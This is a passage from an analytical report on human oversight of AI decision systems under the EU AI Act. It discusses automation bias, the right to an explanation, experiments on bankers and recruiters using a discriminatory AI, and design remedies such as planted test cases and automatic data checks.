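In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe responsibility for addressing automation bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must make it possible for officers to be aware of the bias, but deployers control most of what determines whether officers read the explanations, including workload, bonuses and the paperwork for an override. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

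When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the situations where a mistaken identification does the most harm.

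A second reviewer helps most when the two people think differently. Suppose the bank adopted a similar rule, and a second officer had the same habits as the first but worked independently. If each catches 45% of the errors that contradict her view, together they will catch about 70% of those errors. If each catches 2% of the errors that match a view they share, together they will catch about 4%.

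The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a more demanding standard in its guidance on oversight. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. "Effective" oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. An officer who corrects 16 mistakes and creates 18 of similar seriousness would not meet this standard, even if the bank had carefully recorded her approval of each decision.

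### The right of affected people to an explanation

The AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, this right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on an AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

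*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Refused applicants would then read them too, with a very different motive from the loan officer's. An applicant may know, for example, that she moved $12,000 into her account last week. If the bank tells her that a low balance was among the main reasons for the refusal, she can recognise the mistake at once, without knowing anything about machine learning.

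Someone with a right to an explanation would still have to know about the right, ask for the explanation and understand it. The credit-card applicants whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed often filled gaps in an explanation with plausible guesses. A woman refused because of her gender may also be unable to tell this from an explanation of her own case, because she can't see how the software treated similar men. And the explanation comes after the decision, which may be soon enough for a loan but is too late for someone the police have already stopped in the street.

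### When the duties begin

The duties on human oversight have not begun, because an amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office could therefore use an existing system for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it, and a bank could use one for longer if it did not change the design significantly.

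It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Goodwin, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. On a plain reading, people can already ask for explanations. However, the right applies to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The exemption for existing systems is also worded so broadly that it might exempt them from Article 86. Courts or regulators may have to settle whether someone refused a loan today can rely on the article.

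### Bankers and recruiters with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to test whether they would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

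The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a test of how well they would do a job. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to use applicants' characteristics to predict who would score well or repay a lot.

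The AI had two versions. The "fair" version used age, education, income and the score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. They worked without AI (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, and the choice also affected what the applicant earned. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade. A row of plus or minus signs beside each characteristic showed how it had affected the grade. For example, one applicant might have two pluses for being male and one for being German, while the other had two minuses for being female.

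This made the discrimination about as easy to see as possible. The researchers also told participants in advance that the generic AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. But participants were no less likely to follow it than the fair AI. With either version, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart.

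Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

#### Which step failed?

Gaudeul and colleagues do not report how long participants looked at the plus and minus signs, or whether they could remember them. Some participants may never have noticed that gender counted, while others may have noticed and not minded. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's grades without the reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons made people more or less likely to discriminate.

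Follow-up interviews with thirteen of the professionals suggest that reluctance to override the AI was part of the problem. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer. They were reluctant to challenge their organisation's guidelines, and when its interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the organisation first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common these attitudes are, but an officer who thinks this way could read every explanation, see the discrimination and still approve the result.

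A reviewer might not regard a discriminatory recommendation as an error. In the researchers' own checks, the generic lending model predicted correctly 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, although the researchers had no separate data for a final test. Participants earned more when their applicants performed well, so gender and nationality may have looked like useful information. Unlike an out-of-date balance, which anyone would call a mistake, a recommendation that disadvantages women can be an accurate prediction and still be unjust. A reviewer will correct it only if she has been told, or believes, that accuracy isn't the only standard.

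#### Did the professionals make things worse?

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It compared people who had AI advice with people who had none, which shows the effect of giving bank officers a discriminatory AI. To measure the officers' own effect, we would need to compare their decisions with those the AI would have made alone.

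The generic AI strongly favoured men, but the professionals followed it only slightly more often than chance, so they probably chose more women than the AI alone would have. The fair AI ignored nationality, but the professionals reintroduced nationality bias. The same reluctance to follow the software may therefore have reduced discrimination in one group and added it in another.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than prone to automation bias. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and those with AI help earned no more than those without it. Participants' preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with AI help as without it.

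People overrode the AI's recommendations about 45% of the time, a rate that would impress most auditors, but they rejected the fair AI's recommendations as often as the discriminatory AI's.

### Oversight in police forces, courts and welfare agencies

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that most of them assume people can do this oversight, when the evidence suggests they can't do it reliably. Green also argues that requiring a human check that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

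If an officer corrects 16% of the software's errors, as in the three-step calculation, she has still signed off on the other 84%. The bank can say that a trained person reviewed every decision, and the software company can say that its product only makes recommendations. If the officer lacked the time or information to find those errors, blaming her is unfair and doesn't help the applicants.

Green discusses evidence from three settings in which officials used algorithms on real cases. One was a London trial of facial recognition, in which software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and police officers judged whether each match was credible before stopping anyone. The officers accepted matches that turned out to be wrong, so a human check can let serious errors through. The trial provides little evidence about reading explanations, however, because the officers compared faces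 and did not review the software's reasons.

US judges often receive a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They often detain people whose scores support release. A judge may have learned something in court that the score left out. She may also fear being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, while nobody will find out that a detained defendant would have been harmless. The decision alone doesn't show which of these reasons she had, or how closely she looked at the score.

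The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a score for each family. Some of the scores were wrong, and staff were able to override them. This is good evidence that reviewers can resist a faulty algorithm when the stakes are high. But the scores came without explanations, so staff must have recognised the errors from what else they knew about the cases.

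#### What an override rate can reveal

In all three settings, the records show what officials decided but not what they read. A low override rate or a high approval rate may mean only that the advice was good.

An override rate does set an upper limit on how many errors staff could have corrected, provided someone has estimated the algorithm's error rate separately:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

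Suppose a welfare agency's software is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 3%. Even if every override was justified, they corrected at most 30% of the errors. If they override it in 12% of cases, overrides outnumber errors, and staff might have corrected every error or none. The agency can therefore detect failing oversight from a low override rate, but it can't confirm from a high rate that oversight is working.

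A policy that relies on staff to correct an algorithm's mistakes is difficult to test without knowing how often the algorithm is wrong, and that error rate is hard to measure. A bank rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a child-welfare agency may never learn what happened in a family it decided not to visit.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification through a democratic process before the agency could start using the algorithm. This would move the burden of proof from the individual officer to the institution. Someone would still have to decide individual cases, and an agency could still produce a favourable study from a short trial in which staff knew they were being watched.

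### Why a reviewer may be valuable anyway

The best defence of human oversight is that people can catch errors without reading explanations. The loan officer may never open the panel of reasons but still notice the new bank statement while reading the file. The intensive-care doctors in the experiment by Festor and colleagues rejected most of the unsafe doses without studying the explanations more closely, because they knew what a reasonable dose looked like. The Allegheny staff seem to have done something similar.

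The officer's own knowledge of a case could greatly increase the number of errors she corrects. Suppose she corrects 16 of the software's 100 errors by reading explanations, and notices a quarter of the remaining 84 because she knows the case. If she acts on all of these, she corrects another 21, for a total of 37. More than half of her corrections would then not depend on explanations.

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed made much the same argument. They believed they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and qualities that are hard to put into numbers, and they doubted that software could rate an interview. The experiment did not test this belief, because the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same few facts about each applicant. The professionals' poor results with the AI are therefore weak evidence against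 an officer who has met the applicant or has extra documents in the file.

Local knowledge can't fully replace reading the explanation, though. The pressures that lead an officer to skip the explanation may also lead her to skip the file, which takes longer to read. Reading the explanation could even have saved her time, since she would have known to check the balance first. She also can't learn from one applicant that the software generally ranks women lower. That kind of error appears in the reasons or in a comparison of many cases, even though each file may look sensible on its own.

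Knowledge and prejudice are also hard to tell apart when both are felt as an impression of an applicant. In the experiment, German professionals preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians. A reviewer who says she has a better sense of the person than the software does may be right, or she may be favoring someone who reminds her of herself. Asking her to write down the fact that the software missed would help distinguish the two, because a colleague can check a statement like "The savings arrived last week."

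#### Having someone to answer for the decision

Oversight has a purpose besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has treated meaningful human intervention as contributing to the fairness of automated decisions. Someone who loses a home or custody of a child may reasonably want a human to have considered the case, and a human to complain to. On this view, a reviewer is worth having even if she doesn't make decisions more accurate.

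But this argument holds only if the reviewer considered the case. Suppose a bank officer signs a refusal because the software labelled the applicant "high risk", without looking at the software's reasons or the file. Her signature would suggest that someone had judged the case, when nobody had. If the applicant asks why she was refused, the officer has no reason of her own to give beyond the label. The officer could open the explanation then and read it out, but the applicant would learn no more than if the software had sent her a letter.

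Having to answer to applicants might, however, give officers a reason to read the AI's explanations. The loan officer's wrong refusals usually go unnoticed. If refused applicants ask for explanations and some come back with proof that the balance was wrong, her manager will see those mistakes. Checking a refusal would then be worth more of her time. Whether Article 86 will have this effect is unknown and depends on how many people use the right to an explanation.

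It would also work only for mistakes that someone has the knowledge and the motive to challenge. An applicant who gets a loan she can't afford is unlikely to ask the bank for its reasons, and a child whom a screening tool wrongly scores as safe can't ask for them.

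## How can oversight be designed for people with limited attention and mixed motives?

Getting people to read more explanations would fix only some of the ways oversight fails. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what a person needs to oversee an AI system well. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer can do this only if she meets four conditions.

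| Condition | What it means | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | A factory worker whose stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and what would help | A loan officer who can't see the applicant's latest bank statement |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, whose mind wanders because nothing ever happens |
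| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A racist admissions officer who overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly |

Explanations mainly help with the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder overseers. They link a system's understandability only to epistemic access, while training could help with all four conditions. Their scheme is conceptual, and they say that some of the links still need testing. An explanation may sometimes affect intentions too, since some of Chan's participants treated borrowers more equally after learning that the AI had taken race and gender into account.

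In this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An officer with two minutes per file may not have time to learn what she needs to know, so it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for the errors she misses.

The scheme also reveals two gaps in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about whether overseers want to do the job properly. They also note that it covers interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention understanding its input. The out-of-date balance in the loan case is an input error.

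### Make checking cheap

People often skip explanations because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. A designer can reduce that effort by putting the evidence next to the recommendation or by pointing to the part that matters. The bank's software could show the balance it used beside the one on the latest statement, so that the officer can see at a glance that they differ.

The chest X-ray experiment by Han and colleagues tested this approach with 26 medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 more senior doctors. Each participant checked 24 X-rays for fluid around the lungs, and the AI was wrong about six of them. Half of the participants had a button that opened the evidence card, which listed signs to look for but didn't give a second opinion or show how confident the AI was.

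When the AI was wrong, participants who had the card looked back at the X-ray more often and for longer. The table shows what they decided. A recorded check means a participant zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card.

| When the AI was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made a recorded check | 28.6% | 37.5% |
| Participant accepted the advice without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
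| Participant correctly rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The two groups differed by nine correct rejections out of 168 cases each, with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. Han and colleagues don't claim that the card improved diagnosis. There were only two possible answers, so people who tossed a coin would have rejected half of the wrong recommendations. The card group had slightly fewer senior doctors (five compared with seven), which may have hidden some of the benefit.

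Participants opened the card in at most 37.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong, because opening it counted as a recorded check. Yet they looked back at the image more, so seeing the button may have reminded them to check. People may not open evidence even when it is easy to reach, so a bank might do better to show the two balances automatically.

When people find an error, it should also be easy for them to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the loan officer can accept the software's advice with one click but must write a memo to override it, the bank is discouraging the corrections it hired her to make.

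Easier overrides also make it easier to reject good advice. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment needed a better way to tell fair recommendations from discriminatory ones, rather than more overrides. Quick checks can help with this only if there is something decisive to check, such as a bank balance, and nothing in a loan applicant's file can prove whether they will repay.

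### Direct attention to doubtful cases

An officer who can't read every explanation could focus on the cases where an error is most likely. The software might show a fuller explanation when its advice is uncertain or differs from her first decision.

Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications, and the officer has time to read 200 of its explanations. Its answer differs from hers in 150 cases, including 60 of its errors. The other 40 errors are among the 850 cases where the two answers match.

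| How she uses her 200 readings | Errors she reads about when the AI disagrees with her | Errors she reads about when the AI agrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| All disputed cases, then 50 others at random | 60 of 60 | about 2 of 40 |

In this invented example, directing her attention raises the number of errors she reads about from 20 to about 62. The main objection is that she reads about almost none of the errors she shares with the software. The bank can estimate how many of these shared errors are getting through by giving the 50 random cases to someone with a different background.

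Using the software's uncertainty instead doesn't depend on the officer's opinion, but it misses mistakes that the software makes with low uncertainty. The software may rate the woman with the old balance as high risk with very little uncertainty, because it can't detect that her balance is out of date.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal version of this idea, called conformal prediction. Instead of giving one answer, the system gives a set of possible answers, built so that

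P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses between them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people decided more accurately on some tasks when they could choose only from the set.

When a decision has only two possible answers, all of the system's misses fall in the single-answer cases that nobody reviews. Suppose α is 5%, and the set for each application contains "will repay", "will default" or both. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so only a single-answer set can miss. If 700 of 1,000 sets contain one answer, up to 50 of those 700 decisions could be wrong on average without breaking the guarantee. Because the guarantee is an average, errors may also be much more common among some kinds of applicant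 than others.

People may also stop looking at cases that the system doesn't flag. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when something needed a response. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events. The researchers told this half that the monitor sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

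The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions it gave, even though the gauges or map contradicted them. But across all 100 events, students with the monitor gave more correct responses (88.7 compared with 83.7). Flagging doubtful cases could similarly improve an officer's decisions overall while making her worse at noticing anything the software fails to flag.

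### Change what reviewers gain and lose

A loan officer who earns a bonus for repaid loans has a reason not to learn that the software discriminates. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look best on paper. The obvious remedy is to separate the roles, so that the person who reviews a recommendation has no financial interest in the outcome.

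Paying officers a fixed salary may help only modestly, because it removes a reason to avoid explanations but doesn't give them a reason to read them. Chan's participants on a fixed bonus opened explanations more often than those paid for repayment, by about nine percentage points, but still left roughly half of the explanations unopened.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people check more when they have a stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while the other four studies all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants having no incentive to review the advice. But experts also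 know more, so they may have caught the errors because they recognised them, not because they tried harder.

#### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many organisations ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the system. Sterz and colleagues warn that this can backfire, because an overseer who doubts she can justify an override may let a bad recommendation stand. Requiring a reason for accepting recommendations too would remove this incentive to agree. It would also give a bank officer a reason of her own to offer applicants who ask why they were refused.

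If an officer reviews 1,000 applications and writes about each one for just a minute, the writing takes almost 17 hours. If she instead writes a ten-minute memo only when she overrides the software, and does so 40 times, it takes less than seven hours. An officer who had to write about every application would probably also start copying the software's reasons. A narrower question, such as "What is the balance on the latest statement?", might work better because she can't answer it without opening the file. These predictions are based on the evidence about effort, and researchers would need to test them directly with both right and wrong advice.

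#### Does accountability make people more careful?

Sterz and colleagues use "accountability" to mean an obligation to explain and justify what one has done. A loan officer who expects to be asked why she refused a loan has a reason to look at the file before deciding. But experiments on whether accountability improves people's use of automation have had mixed results.

In a 2019 student thesis, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. Wilkins adds that earlier studies of accountability had an authority figure present, so their results may not apply when people answer only to a machine. At a bank, for example, an automatic log of clicks may not have the same effect as a manager who asks questions.

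The results were weaker with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case imposing accountability on other pilots won't make them more careful.

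A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless the researchers had made them accountable. Accountability may therefore help most when the aid is often wrong. However, most banks would not keep software that was wrong 40% of the time, and the four groups of about 13 students were too small for a precise estimate.

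Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested ways of reducing automation bias in hiring. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that emphasising people's responsibility for the final decision didn't help, but showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. A statement in the bank's handbook that "the officer remains responsible" may have as little effect unless someone reviews her decisions.

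The officer's decisions also depend on what she has to answer for. If her manager questions her only when a borrower defaults, she will have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, whether or not the software is right. The bank can't easily hold her accountable for accuracy instead, because it rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But it could ask her about a random sample of her approvals and refusals, and judge whether she checked the relevant facts.

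Better evidence may come from *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027. Participants forecast product demand with or without an AI tool, and the researchers vary accountability for the tool's errors separately from trust in it.

### Protect reviewers' time

Holding a bank officer accountable without giving them enough time to check files carefully mostly makes them worry. A researcher writing for Tech Policy Press argues that time shortages and productivity targets lead people to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinising it, and that this is a rational response to their workplace as well as a mental bias. If so, a bank that sets a target of 40 files a day can't expect training to undo the target's effects.

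The evidence for limiting caseloads comes mainly from experiments with time pressure, such as the one with the alien patients. But Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggest that it depends on the task. A bank can't tell from these studies how many files are too many. It could find out by randomly giving some teams smaller caseloads and comparing how many errors the teams catch.

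Smaller caseloads are also expensive. Spending five extra minutes on each of 1,000 applications adds more than 83 hours of work. The bank could spend less by giving officers more time only for large loans or disputed cases, but it would then miss more of the errors that officers and the software both make.

Scheduled breaks have less support as a way to improve decisions. The large Swedish study of nurses found no sign of decision fatigue. Breaks may still help when the work is watching for rare events. Sterz and colleagues recommend making the job varied and not too demanding, and warn that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

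#### Second reviewers and better briefings

Skitka's report also describes an experiment on adding a second person. In the same flight simulator, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the automated monitor. The researchers also gave the students one of three briefings: that they could check the monitor's instructions, that they must check them, or that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error.

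Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must check and 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions, which said only that they could check. The briefing therefore reduced these errors by about a third relative to the ordinary instructions, but it did not help with events that the monitor failed to announce.

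This modestly supports Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Explaining how people go wrong seems to work better than telling them to be careful. But the students worked with the monitor for less than an hour, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through months of routine work.

The result for pairs is discouraging, but a second reviewer at a bank could still help. Both students watched the same screen at the same time, and the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do. Each may have relied on the other to notice anything wrong. A second officer who decides without seeing the first officer's answer can't rely on the first in that way. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an improvement of less than about one error in six.

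Independent review roughly doubles staff costs. To get the most from it, a bank should choose a second officer who has different experience and training from the first and doesn't work beside them.

### Test reviewers with known cases

The bank can test whether any of these changes work by planting cases to which it knows the answer. Skitka and Han used this method when they deliberately gave participants wrong instructions or diagnoses. The bank could add an error to old applications, such as a balance that doesn't match the statement, put them in an officer's queue, and count how many of the errors she catches.

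The test should include sound recommendations too, or an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Some cases could come in pairs that differ only in the applicant's gender, with each officer seeing only one case from each pair. If officers approve the men more often than the women, they are failing to remove the bias or adding their own. Such a test can reveal shared prejudice that no single explanation would show.

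Twenty planted errors are too few to decide an officer's bonus. If she catches 10 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But if 50 officers each receive 20 test cases and catch half of them overall, the bank can estimate the group's average to within roughly three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if officers differ a lot. Test cases are therefore better for judging a new screen or caseload than for ranking individuals.

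The tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Han and colleagues set the AI to be right in 75% of cases because more frequent errors might have led participants to distrust it. If 5% of an officer's files contain planted errors but only 1% contain real ones, she may become more suspicious of the software than its error rate warrants. She may also learn to recognise the planted errors and catch few others, and the bank can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of.

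Officers may resent being tested without knowing when. The bank could tell them that it runs tests, and it could publish only group results. Publishing only group results would also make it easier to admit that a heavy caseload was causing the errors.

### Explanations that respond to arousal

The researchers who ran the lottery experiments hope to develop "arousal-sensitive" systems, which would adapt explanations to the reader's emotional state or situation. Paderborn University says the findings could eventually help in medicine, where people often must make decisions under stress. For example, a system might detect a doctor's racing heart and cut a long list of reasons to the three most important.

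The evidence is still too weak to build such a system. It comes mostly from choices between lotteries, whereas a doctor has to tell good advice from bad. If the AI is wrong, an explanation that makes an agitated doctor more likely to follow its advice will do harm.

Sensor errors are another obstacle. Suppose a sensor detects 80% of agitated moments and wrongly reports agitation in 20% of calm ones. If officers were agitated 10% of the time, the sensor would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones in every 1,000 moments. If each alarm shortened an explanation, more than two-thirds of the shortened explanations would go to calm officers.

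EU law may rule out such systems for most employees. Article 5 of the AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. A bank that wanted better lending decisions would struggle to claim either reason. A hospital might argue that the system protects patients, but it would need to show that its purpose was safety and not monitoring staff.

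It is less clear whether arousal counts as an emotion. The Act's introductory text distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that detects only sleepiness may therefore fall outside the ban. One that uses a racing heart to infer that an officer is anxious probably falls within it, and one that just records "high arousal" could fall on either side.

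A designer could avoid this problem by having the software respond to the situation instead of inferring how the officer feels. The software already records the length of the queue, the officer's pace and the size of the loan. It could shorten the explanation when time is limited, or delay a large decision until the queue is shorter. This would still need testing, because a shorter explanation may make people more likely to follow the AI's advice without making their decisions more accurate.

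### Put safeguards where no single reader is needed

All of these remedies depend on somebody paying attention at the right moment, but some errors can be stopped before they reach that person. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and the last two can be changed without any officer becoming more careful.

The out-of-date balance is the clearest example. Before the software scores an application, a simple program could compare the balance with the latest statement and stop the process if they differ. Suppose 30 of the software's 100 errors come from old data, and the program finds 27 of them. That is more than the 23 errors the officer corrected by reading explanations in the earlier example, and it takes none of her time. The bank could also show applicants the data it plans to use and let them correct it before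 the decision. Some wouldn't look, but applicants have a much stronger motive to check than the officer does.

Discrimination is harder to prevent, but it too is easier to find across many cases than in one. The bank could run each application through the software twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and compare the scores. This wouldn't catch indirect discrimination. If the software penalises employment gaps, and more women have them because they cared for children, changing "female" to "male" leaves the penalty in place. The bank would also need to compare approval and repayment rates for men and women, and decide how much accuracy it was willing to give up for fairness. Managers and regulators should make that decision because they can be held accountable for it, rather than leaving it to each officer late in the working day.

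These safeguards have drawbacks. The bank has to pay for them before it knows which errors will occur, and they catch only the errors somebody anticipated. A fault in an automatic check affects every application, not just those one officer handles. An automatic check also can't listen to an applicant with unusual circumstances or explain a refusal to her. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight altogether, since people have caught errors that automated systems made. The officer would still handle the cases that need judgement, with more time for each one.

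She might also become less watchful. The students with an automated monitor missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. If the bank's new program compares balances but not income, officers who rely on it may stop noticing when an applicant's salary is wrong. The bank would need to plant some errors that the program isn't designed to find and see whether anyone still catches them.
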